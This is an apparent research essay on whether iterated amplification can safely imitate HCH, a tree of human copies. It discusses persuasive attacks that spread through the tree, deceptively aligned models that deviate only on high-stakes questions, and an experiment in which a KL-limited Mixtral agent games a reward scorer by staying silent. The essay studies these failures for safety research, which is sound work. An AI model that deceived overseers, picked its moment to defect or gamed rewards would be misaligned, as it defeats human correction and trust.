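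But training a new model from fresh weights removes only what was stored in the old weights. Tang and colleagues found that a teacher model's preferences could pass to a student with different starting weights. This happened in 26 of 30 pairs when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities. In iterated amplification, H writes the training answers, which may filter out some of these preferences, but H's answers include material from the previous model. Fresh weights also don't guarantee that the new model will generalize as HCH would.

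The remaining reply is to require exact equivalence again after every round of training. This is logically enough, because if the final model matches HCH on every possible question, its earlier weights and how they changed don't matter. But the developers can't reuse an earlier demonstration of equivalence, because it applied to the model before the update. They need a new demonstration after every update, even a small one made to fix a single bad answer, before anyone relies on the updated model.

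## Is HCH itself safe to copy exactly?

An exact copy of HCH reproduces its faults, so proving a match after every update is worthwhile only if HCH is safe to copy. The argument that an exact copy would be safe assumes in its first premise that HCH is aligned. In 2021, Christiano called that premise probably false.

### A tree of well-meaning people

As Section 2 described, Hubinger defends the premise by arguing that HCH is "just a bunch of humans" who can be instructed not to run arbitrary computer programs by hand. The instruction matters because anyone with pencil and paper can carry out a program one step at a time, and a billion people could carry out a large one. If that program were a dangerous AI, the tree would return the AI's answers, however decent the people were.

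Christiano instead defends amplification by arguing that specific optimization pressures inside a system cause misalignment. If the people at the start aren't doing that kind of optimization, and combining their work doesn't introduce any, the tree shouldn't act against its users. The same reasoning then applies to the next, larger tree. He doesn't claim that a whole inherits the alignment of its parts, which would be like saying that a system made of aligned neurons must be aligned.

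Yudkowsky thinks people can act on their good intentions only to the extent that they understand what they are doing. He uses John Searle's Chinese Room as an example, in which a man who speaks only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols to produce sensible replies in Chinese. If one of those replies is a restaurant order, the man can't order what he likes, because he doesn't know what the symbols mean.

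Yudkowsky's test case for HCH is a team of workers who each exist for one day. They know arithmetic at the start and are bright enough to understand algebra by the evening. Together they have to invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of weights, so it has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. The method uses information from this table without writing it out.

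Yudkowsky picked this example because it has no obvious everyday metaphor. Anyone who has been in a car has some feeling for acceleration, which is a second derivative, but that feeling wouldn't enable anyone to design with Hessian-free optimization. If the tree invents the method anyway, the workers will be like a dog trained to operate a computer, carrying out steps that none of them understands. Letting them break the rules whenever their consciences objected wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell whether the tree was using the method for good or evil.

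AlphaGo, the usual analogy for amplification, doesn't reassure him. The rules of Go determine who won regardless of what the program believes, so AlphaGo's training has an outside check. HCH has only its members' opinions of how well they are doing. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than a person thinking for an unlimited time, but he expects people to eventually converge on good enough answers, even if each has little time.

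Yudkowsky's argument shows that good members don't guarantee a good tree, but not that HCH would be bad. No engineer understands every part of an airliner, yet the engineers' desire to prevent crashes affects the finished aircraft, because each of them knows what their part is for and can check how it fits with the parts around it. But engineers spend years learning to do this, while the workers in HCH have a day. Yudkowsky himself thought that a civilization of long-lived Christianos could do good things. Christiano said that his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far anyone can break thinking into pieces, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

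### Sensible steps with a bad result

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano gives an example that supports the critics. He asks whether a group of corrigible people would itself be corrigible, meaning honest, cooperative and willing to help others notice and correct mistakes. One person in the group might ask a copy, "What does the user want?", and then ask another copy which action is best according to the description that comes back. Both questions sound harmless, but together they make the tree search for the action that scores highest on a rough description of the user's values. If the user is a health minister and the description mentions shorter waiting lists, the top-scoring action might be to stop patients from joining them.

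Hubinger's instruction doesn't forbid this example, because nobody in it runs a program by hand. Christiano concludes that, besides good sense, the people in the tree need to know which kinds of optimization cause trouble and avoid them. He thinks a sufficiently paranoid person might manage this today, but realistically he expects it to go well only because he expects progress on the theory.

A commenter on Hubinger's proposal argued that the instructions would also have to forbid searching through possible texts for the one that people approve of most. Without such limits, the commenter said, HCH belongs in the same class as the approval-based methods that Hubinger trusts less. But many problems may be insoluble without that kind of search.

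HCH could easily end up selecting answers for how convincing they are. As Christiano told Daniel Filan in a December 2021 interview, if a person can recognize a good answer, then enough people can find one by trying things. Suppose that each of the billion people in the bottom row of the ten-level tree writes a different proposal, and everyone above passes up the most convincing of the ten they receive. The proposal that reaches the top will be the most convincing of the billion, but it may be wrong.

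Another commenter objected to the phrase "a bunch of humans" because human society is also a bunch of humans, and it often does things that the commenter couldn't imagine any intelligent person deciding to do. The comparison is a little unfair to HCH. Much of what goes wrong in a society happens because people want different things and so mislead each other, which copies of Hugh have less reason to do. But when an argument fools one person in a society, someone else will usually see the mistake and disagree, whereas Hugh's copies all have the same weaknesses.

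### Arguments that spread

Christiano separates random lapses from attacks. He imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. In the ten-level tree, with its 1.1 billion person-days, that would happen to about 1,100 copies every time someone asked a question. If three copies did each job, and the majority prevailed, two of them would have to lapse at once. With independent lapses, the chance of this is about

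$$3 \times (10^{-6})^2 = 3 \times 10^{-12}$$

per job, or roughly one in 300 for the whole tree. Christiano thinks that combining people in some such way probably can make a group more reliable than its members.

This does not protect against an attack, Christiano's word for a sequence of messages that makes a person stop cooperating. If a clever argument would persuade Hugh to sabotage the project, it would also persuade ten copies of Hugh.

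Saunders (2018), drawing partly on comments by Wei Dai, describes in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* how an attack could spread. The attack might be a misleading philosophical argument, a blackmail threat, or an input that exploits a quirk of the human mind, as an optical illusion does. Someone might hide it in the original question, or a copy might stumble on it. Once one copy has succumbed, he can include the attack in his messages to others. An attack that starts in the bottom row of the ten-level tree reaches the top if only nine more copies succumb.

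Instructions are a weak defense, because people follow them only while they think they should. In a deliberately silly example from one discussion of HCH, Hugh is asked for the capital of France, but he knows that answering "42" will save the world and that any other answer will doom it. Hugh will say "42", and so will HCH. He is right to ignore the question here, but he would do the same if someone had merely convinced him that the world was at stake.

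Copying Hugh more faithfully doesn't help either. A skeptic of such schemes argued that sufficiently complicated uses would eventually break even a perfectly simulated person, because they would break the real person too.

### Showing each person only small messages

Christiano proposes to prevent attacks by never letting anyone in the tree read anything complicated enough to be one. In a procedure called meta-execution, no copy of the human sees the whole question. Each sees a small piece, decides what to do with it, and can pass other material along without reading it.

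To explain why this might work, Christiano proposes a provisional measure of complexity. Imagine a person who makes up questions at random, with no bad intentions, and let $\mu(Q)$ be the probability that the result is the question $Q$. The complexity of $Q$ in bits is then

$$k(Q) = -\log_2 \mu(Q),$$

so questions that hardly anyone would think of count as complex. The hope is that the tree can keep splitting a question into less complex ones until it reaches a basic level, and that even the simplest attack is more complex than anything at that level.

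Splitting should reduce complexity if the same subquestion comes up in many different questions. "When did this happen?" could be part of asking whether an event helped to cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Suppose that each question has $N$ subquestions, and that half the time the imagined person makes up a question by picking a random subquestion of another random question. If $Q'$ is a subquestion of $Q_1, Q_2, \dots$, then

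$$\mu(Q') \ge \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i).$$

So $Q'$ is less complex than $Q_1$ whenever $Q_1$ accounts for less than $1/(2N)$ of that sum. With 16 subquestions the limit is 1/32, so someone who sees only the subquestion must be missing about five bits of information about where it came from. Christiano says this can't be the right definition and expects a better one.

Christiano feels fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would not include an attack on a careful, well-briefed person. He feels fairly unsafe assuming the same of $10^{30}$, and isn't sure where in between attacks would start to appear. Ten people writing questions full time could check the lower figure in 50 years, based on his estimate that they could produce about two million a year. But he suspects that a little deliberate effort would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, which would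 cut the equivalent search to between three weeks and five years. Even at the fastest of those rates, $10^{30}$ questions would take $5 \times 10^{20}$ years.

These figures also show why searching for a convincing proposal is worrying. A hundred million random questions correspond to about 27 bits of selection, and picking the most convincing of a billion random messages corresponds to about 30. A tree that lets people read whole messages could therefore exceed the level Christiano is comfortable with, even if nobody meant to attack it.

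Saunders converts the range from $10^8$ to $10^{30}$ into message sizes of 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a coarse grayscale image. At the safe end of that range, a person in the tree could read a short sentence but not a paragraph.

Saunders points out that with so few possible inputs, a lookup table could replace the person. This table is small enough to build, unlike the table of HCH's answers in Section 3. At 30 seconds an entry, 100 million entries would take about 400 working years, so 400 people could finish it in a year. Inspectors could then look for bad entries before anyone used the table. They still couldn't check every way the tree might combine the entries. One reader compared splitting up tasks to programming, where the mistakes are often in how the pieces fit together.

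### What the remedy costs

Christiano accepts that people restricted in this way would lose abilities. In an example he credits to Dai, a person who has learned French from many examples can translate a sentence but can't explain how, so no one can divide the job among people who each see a word or two. The translation gets worse. After enough rounds, the tree may contain no knowledge of French, and its output may be a suggestion to consult a dictionary. Christiano thinks this could be acceptable if the tree learns to use outside help, such as human translators, safely.

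Pictures are a more hopeful case. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two people argue about what an image shows. One player says it is a cat because it has pointed ears, then supports the claim about the ears by pointing to two lines that meet at about 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. He found that the honest player could win quite easily, and took this as strong evidence that a tree of people who each see very little could classify images. A commenter replied that this works only where people can describe the difference. Most people can tell apart two friends who look alike, but couldn't list the features that distinguish them.

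Saunders concludes that in the small-message version, people must first work out how to reason explicitly, in tiny steps, and the AI learns from that rather than learning to reason from people. They would have to do much of the hard work before training began, including defining corrigibility precisely and specifying how to make progress on philosophical questions. Seeing this made Saunders more nervous about the approach. Hubinger believes that people in the tree need to see large messages and doubts that the small-message version can do very much. The version of HCH he has in mind is therefore the one most vulnerable to attacks.

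Dai suggested combining the two by having a tree that reads whole messages design the small-message tree, or write its table, after which people would stop using the first tree. A reader objected that if an attack had already taken over the first tree, the design it produced could contain the same attack, which would then take over the people checking it. The reply was that a tree of $10^{20}$ people might be almost certain to run into an attack, while one of $10^{15}$ might not and might still be large enough for the job. These numbers were illustrative, and nobody knows at what size the danger begins.

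### Safe at what level of ability?

Hubinger responded to some of the criticism by saying that a ban on running arbitrary programs might make HCH less capable but wouldn't make it less aligned. A commenter replied that aligning HCH is trivial if ability doesn't matter, because everyone in the tree could be told to answer only simple arithmetic questions. That HCH would never recommend any policy, disastrous or good.

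Hubinger conceded the point and restated his claim. He thinks that if developers take actual people and give them careful instructions, the resulting HCH is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. He preferred to discuss HCH for a specific person, because nobody knows what strange arrangements HCH might need to reach a specific level of ability.

That is a reasonable way to study HCH, but the argument for a safe copy has to be about a single version of it. The first premise must specify the person, the instructions, the size of the messages and the questions people will ask, and that version must be both safe and useful on those questions. It isn't enough to show that the arithmetic version is safe and that another version, with few restrictions, could advise a government. Most of the measures that make HCH safer also make it less capable.

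Christiano's later remarks suggest less confidence that any version of HCH is aligned. In February 2021 he commented on Michael Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), which proposed an imitation method with a bound on the probability of dangerous events. He thought that running a faithful enough simulation of HCH with a method like this was a plausible route to an aligned AI for someone with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever finish. But he added that even this wouldn't solve the problem, "since HCH is probably not aligned". He gave no reasons there, so the remark is better evidence of his opinion than of any particular flaw in HCH.

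Christiano was more specific about ability in his December 2021 interview with Filan. The question "What is the height of the Eiffel Tower?" can't be split into easier questions, because someone has to go and look. A neural network picks up many facts like this from its training data, so it may contain facts that a tree of people could never work out. Christiano had therefore become interested in giving people a reference manual. Training would produce the manual and then improve it according to how well people predicted things with its help. They would be asked to treat it as the work of someone benevolent who wanted them to succeed.

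This might make the tree much more capable, but it also gives everyone in it a reason to trust a document that no person wrote. If the manual contained an attack, every copy might read it. Christiano also doubted that a text-only manual could hold all the knowledge in a large network.

In a July 2023 discussion of OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, Christiano contrasted OpenAI's plan with iterated amplification, saying the plan "doesn't depend on goodness of HCH". This implies that the usual argument for iterated amplification does. He also thought the method was unlikely to keep working indefinitely without major conceptual progress. Dai then asked for the latest thinking on whether HCH is good, having searched and found little, especially in its favor. Dai pointed out that people are overconfident about almost everything, including ethics, and asked why HCH would still be good to imitate.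 One possible reply is the 2018 hope that people would eventually converge on good enough answers, but that assumes what Dai was questioning.

### What an exact copy inherits

This leaves the first premise much less secure than the inference that relies on it, though it doesn't prove that every useful version of HCH is unsafe.

Suppose a minister pastes a long report into a question, and the report contains an argument that fools the copies of Hugh in HCH. If HCH would then recommend a disastrous policy 40% of the time, a model that answers exactly as HCH does will too.

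Better internals can't change this. Suppose M contains a part that detects the trick and tries to protect the minister. If that part makes M refuse in even one in a hundred of the cases where HCH would have given the bad advice, M's probabilities no longer match HCH's, and M is not an exact copy. An exact copy must give the bad advice exactly as often as HCH would, so the well-meaning part can have no effect on M's answers. The alien schemer in Section 3 has no effect for the same reason.

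People can still protect themselves by changing how they use M. The minister could remove the report, ask about it one claim at a time, or have independent experts check the advice. These precautions would also make HCH safer to consult, so they fit the original argument. They may matter more for M, because someone with access to M could try a million versions of the report and send the minister the one that works best. Nobody can run such tests on HCH, because it is imaginary.

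The other option is to build a model that refuses to answer questions that would fool HCH. That model would be safer than HCH on those questions, but its developers would have deliberately given up exact equivalence, and they would need another way to tell whether a departure from HCH was helpful or harmful.

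## How much safety survives if the match is close but not exact?

No real training run can produce an exact copy of HCH, and developers might also depart from it on purpose to avoid its faults. A near match would still be very valuable if it were close on every question. Suppose that, whatever anyone asks, M's chance of giving any particular kind of answer is within one in a million of HCH's. Then the chance of disaster from following M's answer is at most one in a million higher than from following HCH's.

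Training and testing measure only the average error over many questions. A model that matches HCH exactly on 999,999 of every million questions, and always gives a disastrous answer to the other one, has an average error of one in a million.

### A billion chances to go wrong

Even errors that fall at random add up in a system as large as HCH. Suppose developers train a model to imitate one day of Hugh's work and then run it in place of every person in the ten-level tree, which makes about 1.11 billion consultations. If the model does something Hugh wouldn't have done once in every million consultations, it will deviate about 1,100 times on each question put to the tree, as often as Hugh's own one-in-a-million lapses in Section 6. To expect fewer than 0.01 deviations, which leaves roughly a 1% chance of any at all, the developers need a rate below

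$$\frac{0.01}{1{,}111{,}111{,}111} \approx 9 \times 10^{-12},$$

or about one in 110 billion.

Iterated amplification doesn't run the whole tree at the end, but its errors can build up in the same way. Let $e$ be the chance that a round of distillation puts a new error into an answer, and let $c$ be the chance that one bad subanswer spoils the answer H writes. With ten subanswers, the chance $p_k$ of a spoiled answer after round $k$ satisfies

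$$p_k \le e + 10\,c\,p_{k-1}.$$

If H never catches a bad subanswer, $c$ is 1, and ten rounds can again multiply $e$ by 1.11 billion. If one bad subanswer in five gets through, ten rounds multiply $e$ by at most 1,023, so an error rate of one in a million becomes at most about one in a thousand. If only one in twenty gets through, the error rate less than doubles, however many rounds there are. H can therefore make up for much random error by checking subanswers, but will do worse against errors that look like good answers.

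Current models err far more often than once in a million answers, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each.

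If every try had failed independently 3% of the time, only $0.97^{16}$, or 61%, of the groups would have passed. The real figure is higher because the failures are concentrated in a few groups, and the single-try average doesn't show which ones. These error rates are probably higher than for easy questions in general, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had gotten wrong. They also measure correctness, not agreement with a person. People working alone got 91% of the original questions right, so an exact imitator of one of them would have scored lower than the best models.

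### One deviation at the top

A random deviation in the ten-level tree will probably do little damage. Nine times in ten it lands in the bottom row, and the nine copies of Hugh above it have a chance to notice it. It lands on the copy who writes the final answer only once in 1.11 billion times.

A deceptively aligned model can choose where to deviate. Suppose it imitates Hugh faithfully except at the top of the tree, which it recognizes because the question comes from a government rather than another Hugh. It then deviates in one consultation out of 1.11 billion, a rate of $9 \times 10^{-10}$. That is about 1,100 times lower than the rate of the model that errs at random once in a million, but this deviation corrupts every answer the tree gives. The model could make itself harder to catch by also imitating Hugh at the top, except when the government's question matters to the model's own goal.

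For the same reason, $c$ in the calculation above depends on the kind of error as well as on the people in the tree. They might catch 19 in 20 accidental errors but none of the errors that a capable model designed to get past them.

### Close in what respect?

In 2018, Yudkowsky granted that an exact imitation of a human would be as aligned as the human, and asked how quickly that guarantee weakens as the imitation becomes less accurate. He answered that it depends on what the imitation gets wrong.

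A model's outputs might differ only slightly from the person's by some numerical measure. Yudkowsky expected the safety guarantee to disappear quickly if something clever chooses the differences. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" differ by one character, and one altered line in a long program might be enough to hide a transmitter.

Suppose the model behaves exactly like Christiano, but with an IQ five points lower. Yudkowsky thought that if people know for sure this is the only difference, they have a pretty good guarantee against Rubik's Cube solvers that secretly send phone signals. A slightly duller Christiano still wouldn't want to build one. But it's hard to see how developers could know that their model falls short only in ability. They would also need to recheck whether the tree is safe, because slightly duller people may fall for arguments that the originals would have resisted.

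The weakest case is a model that only passes the Turing test, meaning a person can't tell it from a human. This gives no protection against harms that a person can't detect, and Yudkowsky thinks this leaves an enormous range of lethal possibilities. For the same reason, he thinks people can't make a superintelligence safe by inspecting its answers before using them.

Developers have an incentive to adopt the weaker standards because they take fewer resources to meet. Yudkowsky worried that by the time imitation became practical, developers would have relaxed the standard so far that what they were imitating was no longer very intelligent, no longer human, or no longer known to be aligned.

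The duller Christiano is reassuring because, although the model sometimes fails to do what Christiano would do, it doesn't do harmful things that he wouldn't. A numerical version of this would be very useful. If the model is at most $1+r$ times as likely as HCH to give any particular answer, then any disaster is at most $1+r$ times as likely as under HCH, and a disaster that HCH would never cause can't happen. A small average distance from HCH doesn't guarantee either of these.

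### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator with nearly this property. Earlier theory had assumed that the world restarts after each attempt, so damage from one attempt doesn't carry over to the next. Even then, errors can compound, because one mistake may lead the imitator into situations that the demonstrator never faced. The paper cites a result by Ross and Bagnell that an error rate of $e$ per step can grow to as much as $T^2e$ over $T$ steps. With an error rate of one in a million and 1,000 steps, that limit is 1, while adding up the errors would give 0.001.

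The new imitator learns while it acts, in a world that never restarts. It begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, Hugh, and gives each a prior weight. The list may be infinite but must be countable. The central assumption, called realizability, is that the true model of Hugh is on the list, with prior weight $w$. Whenever Hugh acts, the imitator uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the models that predicted what he did.

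Before each action, the imitator ranks the models by their current weight. It takes a model seriously if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number that the developers choose. For each possible action $a$, it then uses the lowest probability that any of these top models gives:

$$\pi(a) = \min_{m \,\in\, \text{top models}} m(a), \qquad \theta = 1 - \sum_a \pi(a).$$

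If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability $\theta$, the imitator asks Hugh to choose.

Suppose two models remain. One gives Hugh a 70% chance of prescribing drug A and a 30% chance of drug B, and the other gives 60% and 40%. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any remaining model gives it, so it prescribes A 60% of the time and B 30% of the time, and asks Hugh in the other 10% of cases. Now suppose there is also a third model, which has predicted Hugh perfectly until today but gives a 100% chance that he will now email the hospital's passwords to a stranger. Every action then has a probability of zero under at least one model, so the imitator has to ask Hugh, and his reply eliminates the third model.

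The safety argument is short. Let $h(a)$ be Hugh's own probability of doing $a$. As long as the true model is among the top models, the minimum can't exceed $h(a)$, and when the imitator asks, Hugh chooses for himself. The total chance of $a$ is therefore at most

$$h(a) + \theta\,h(a) = (1+\theta)\,h(a).$$

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among the top ones forever with a probability of at least $1-\alpha/w$, so setting $\alpha$ to a hundredth of $w$ gives at least 99%. They also limit how often the imitator asks. If there are $|A|$ possible actions, then

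$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \le s, \qquad s = |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

The sum has a finite limit, so the questions must become rarer, although they may never stop.

The main theorem concerns events. Suppose Hugh would have a probability $p$ of causing some bad event within $t$ steps. While the true model stays among the top ones, the imitator's probability of causing it is at most

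$$\frac{t^2 s}{\Big(\log\dfrac{t^2 s}{27p} - 3\log\log\Big(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\Big)\Big)^3}.$$

This requires the world and Hugh to respond the same way to an action regardless of who chose it. The bound falls to zero as $p$ does.

But the bound falls extremely slowly as $p$ shrinks. Even in a generous case, with two possible actions, one step, $w$ equal to one in a thousand and $\alpha$ a hundredth of that, $s$ is about $4.8 \times 10^{19}$, and the bound is below 1 only when $p$ is less than about one in $10^{1{,}600{,}000}$. The theorem therefore gives developers no useful bound on an event that Hugh might cause even once in a trillion years. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $\alpha$ "unfortunate" and aren't sure whether anyone can improve it. The result is valuable mainly for things that Hugh would never do under any circumstances, because those have $p=0$ and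 the imitator never does them either.

The method can work much better than the bound suggests. In a toy example, the demonstrator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, who would quit if it became clear that the recommendations didn't follow their preferences. The imitator chose among about half a million models of the demonstrator. In 20 runs of roughly 12,000 recommendations each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit.

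Cohen and colleagues name two main weaknesses: the list must include the truth, and developers must choose $\alpha$ well without knowing $w$. They admit that in many settings no model will match the real demonstrator exactly.

HCH adds a further problem because the imitator needs someone to ask, and nobody can ask HCH. Developers could instead imitate Hugh and build the tree from copies of the imitator, or use the method in every round of amplification. A reader of Michael Cohen's 2021 post about the theorem objected that slight drift in each round may add up to a large drift over many rounds. Cohen thought the bounds for successive rounds would chain together but "would definitely grow".

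### How many questions would it have to ask?

In the comments on Michael Cohen's post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy sketched a simpler algorithm that shows what the number of questions depends on. Every answer is 0 or 1, and every hypothesis about the person makes a definite prediction. The developers know an upper bound $\varepsilon$ on the total prior weight of the malign hypotheses, those that would betray them, and a lower bound $\delta$ on the prior weight of the true hypothesis. They start by discarding every hypothesis with a prior weight below $\delta$.

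Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the total prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and 1. In each round, the algorithm follows these rules:

- If $p_0 > p_1 + \varepsilon$, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 1, answer 0.
- If $p_1 > p_0 + \varepsilon$, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 0, answer 1.
- Otherwise, ask the person, and discard every hypothesis that predicted wrongly.

When 0 leads by more than $\varepsilon$, it would still lead if all the malign hypotheses disappeared, so they can't have decided the answer. When the algorithm has to ask, the two sides have nearly equal weight, so the person's reply removes about half of the total. After about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ questions, the remaining weight is down to around $\varepsilon$. From then on each question removes at least one hypothesis, and since each weighs at least $\delta$, there can be only about $\varepsilon/\delta$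 of them left. The total is roughly

$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand and $\delta$ is one in a million, the algorithm uses around ten questions in the first stage and 1,000 in the second.

Kosoy assumed that asking is always safe, and that any predictor without malign hypotheses is safe. The second assumption isn't obvious because, as Kosoy noted elsewhere in the thread, a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a different harmless hypothesis.

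The $\varepsilon/\delta$ term addresses a hard case Christiano raised. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely hypotheses, only one of them true, and $N$ decisions, any of which could be catastrophic. At each decision, one hypothesis disagrees with the other $N-1$. The majority is right every time except once, when the one that disagrees is the true hypothesis. The imitator can't identify that decision in advance, so it has to ask all $N$ times. Christiano thought the prior weight of the true hypothesis was probably less than $2^{-10^{14}}$, which would make $N$ absurdly large. Cohen replied that most wrong hypotheses would make ordinary mistakes, so ordinary evidence would quickly eliminate them. After that, what matters is the true hypothesis's weight relative to those that predict just as well until a decision where their error would be catastrophic.

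Christiano accepted that Kosoy's algorithm settles how many questions are needed for people who always answer the same way. He guessed that the number would rise to about $(\varepsilon/\delta)^2$ for people whose answers vary, because a malign hypothesis could then shift the probabilities slightly without being clearly wrong. But he thought that $\varepsilon/\delta$ might well be $2^{100}$ or more. If a model takes a trillion bits to describe, it wouldn't surprise him if an honest one needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one. The honest model would be only one part in ten billion longer, but each extra bit halves its prior weight, so 100 extra bits reduce it by a factor of $2^{100}$. At one question a second, $2^{100}$ questions would take $4 \times 10^{22}$ years.

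HCH also needs each imitation to be extraordinarily good. Suppose an imitator keeps the chance of any action below $1+r$ times Hugh's. Over a tree of $N$ consultations, the limit for the whole tree is

$$(1+r)^N \approx e^{rN}.$$

For the ten-level tree with $r$ at one in a million, this is about $10^{482}$, so the bound gives no protection. With $r = 1/N$ it is about 2.7. Christiano therefore suggested that HCH may need an error as small as $1/N$, and he expected the number of questions to grow at least as fast as $1/r$. Cohen doubted that slower growth was possible. If they are right, developers would have to ask Hugh at least 1.11 billion questions, about as many as there are people in the tree, before they could use the imitator. They could then reuse it for every later question.

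The algorithm also differs from real machine learning. Hubinger pointed out that it compares a large population of hypotheses, while training a neural network follows a path to one model, and the easiest model to find may be a deceptive one. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starts and asking for help when they disagree. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, so they could all be wrong together. Cohen agreed that this could happen and claimed only a theoretical solution, for ideal Bayesian reasoners.

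### Would an imitator wait for its chance?

The ratio $\varepsilon/\delta$ depends on whether a network that imitates people well is likely to be deceptively aligned. Cohen and Hutter think it is not. They restate the argument for deceptive alignment as a choice between two networks. One works out what a person would do and outputs that. The other contains a deceptively aligned planner, which does the same only until deployment. On this argument, training might produce either network, because both fit the training data equally well.

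Cohen and Hutter first object that the original examples of deceptive alignment all involve reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to earn reward. Nobody had given an example with a pure imitator.

They also argue, as in Section 4, that a process that helps with the current prediction needs no beliefs about what happens afterwards, and that a planner without such beliefs has no reason to wait. Their other main objection, from Section 3, is that training would gradually remove a planner that only approves the imitation.

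Training might settle on a deceptive network just because it resembles an honest one. In response to a similar suggestion, Cohen and Hutter argue that training scores an explanation by how well it fits the data, not by how well similar explanations fit, so an advanced learner would make the small correction needed to fit better. That seems right where the data show a difference, but a deceptive network differs from an honest imitator only where there are no data yet, so nothing would prompt the correction.

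The best reply in Hubinger's exchange with Kosoy concerns simplicity. Hubinger compared two planners that differ only in their goals, $U$. If $K$ is the length of the shortest program for something, then

$$K(M_{\text{aligned}}) - K(M_{\text{deceptive}}) \approx K(U_{\text{aligned}}) - K(U_{\text{deceptive}}).$$

Almost any long-term goal gives a planner a reason to behave well in training, so the deceptive planner's goal can be very short. The aligned planner's goal has to specify what people want, so it is probably long. A learner that favors short programs would then favor the deceptive planner.

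Cohen argued for the opposite conclusion, however, because an honest imitator needn't be a planner with a goal. A treacherous model has to work out both what Hugh would do and when to betray him, so removing the second part would leave a shorter, honest model. Christiano objected that part of a program isn't always shorter than the whole. A short program can write a much longer one and then run it, just as a few lines of code can produce a million digits of pi. A simple planner that has to work out how Hugh thinks might likewise be shorter than any direct description of Hugh. Christiano added that if Cohen were right, developers could just use the simplest model that fits and would need no further solution.

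Neither side has measured these lengths, and a difference of 100 bits in a trillion could decide which side is right. Cohen and Hutter have made deception in imitators look less natural than it first seems, but a plausible argument about simplicity can't assure a developer who needs an error rate below one in 100 billion.

Cohen and Hutter's positive argument, that an imitator which took over the world would be a poor imitation of any human, has also met objections. Matthew Barnett, commenting on their paper in 2024, pointed out that no human has ever controlled humanity because no human has had the ability, so history provides no data on what people would do if they could. Vasco Grilo replied that most people lose interest in more wealth and power after a certain point, and usually gain power gradually, so a good imitator would do the same. Barnett answered that this confuses what people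 want with what they have been able to get. He agreed that imitators are probably safe, but mainly because they are unlikely to become very powerful. That reason doesn't apply to HCH, which is supposed to achieve far more than any person could. Geoffrey Miller noted that some people actively want human extinction, so safety depends on whom the model imitates.

### Searching for what the imitator got wrong

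Cohen and Hutter defend imitators that people run without further training. Developers of language models usually train a base model to predict human text, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. They hope the penalty will stop the final model from doing anything a person wouldn't do. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show how this can fail in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

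The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Section 2, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Unlike an ordinary distance, it allows two sets of probabilities to be close to a third and still infinitely far from each other. Suppose Hugh never reveals a patient's records, but an imperfect imitator does so once in a thousand times. If the final model does so equally often, its divergence from the imitator is zero, and Hugh's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001. But the final model's divergence from Hugh is infinite, because it sometimes does something he never does.

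A more careful imitator may not solve this. An ideal Bayesian imitator has to leave open how Hugh would behave in situations that have never come up, and it should be especially slow to rule out simple behavior. Any model of Hugh can be altered by adding an instruction to behave as before until some new event happens, and then do whatever earns the most reward. If the instruction takes $\Delta$ extra bits to write, the altered model keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. Past data can't lower this ratio, because the two models have made identical predictions so far.

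A reward-seeking agent can exploit this by waiting for the new event and then acting as the altered model predicts, which adds about $\Delta$ bits of divergence once and almost none afterwards. More training data helps only because it leaves fewer simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Similarly, developers of self-driving cars keep encountering new road conditions however much data they collect.

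The theory concerns an ideal reasoner that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Its total divergence from the original Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program rated an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. Starting the silence used much of the allowance, but continuing it used little. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more empty turns. With 10 nats, it did much the same, but less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original Mixtral to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

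An allowance of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 of the human conversations Mixtral learned from had a teacher who kept answering a student with silence. So the agent probably stayed closer to the imitator than to the people. The agent's silence was rude but not catastrophic, and it doesn't confirm the whole theory, since silence is simple for reasons other than earning the most reward. But the result does show that an agent can find behavior that would rarely appear in ordinary samples from the imitator.

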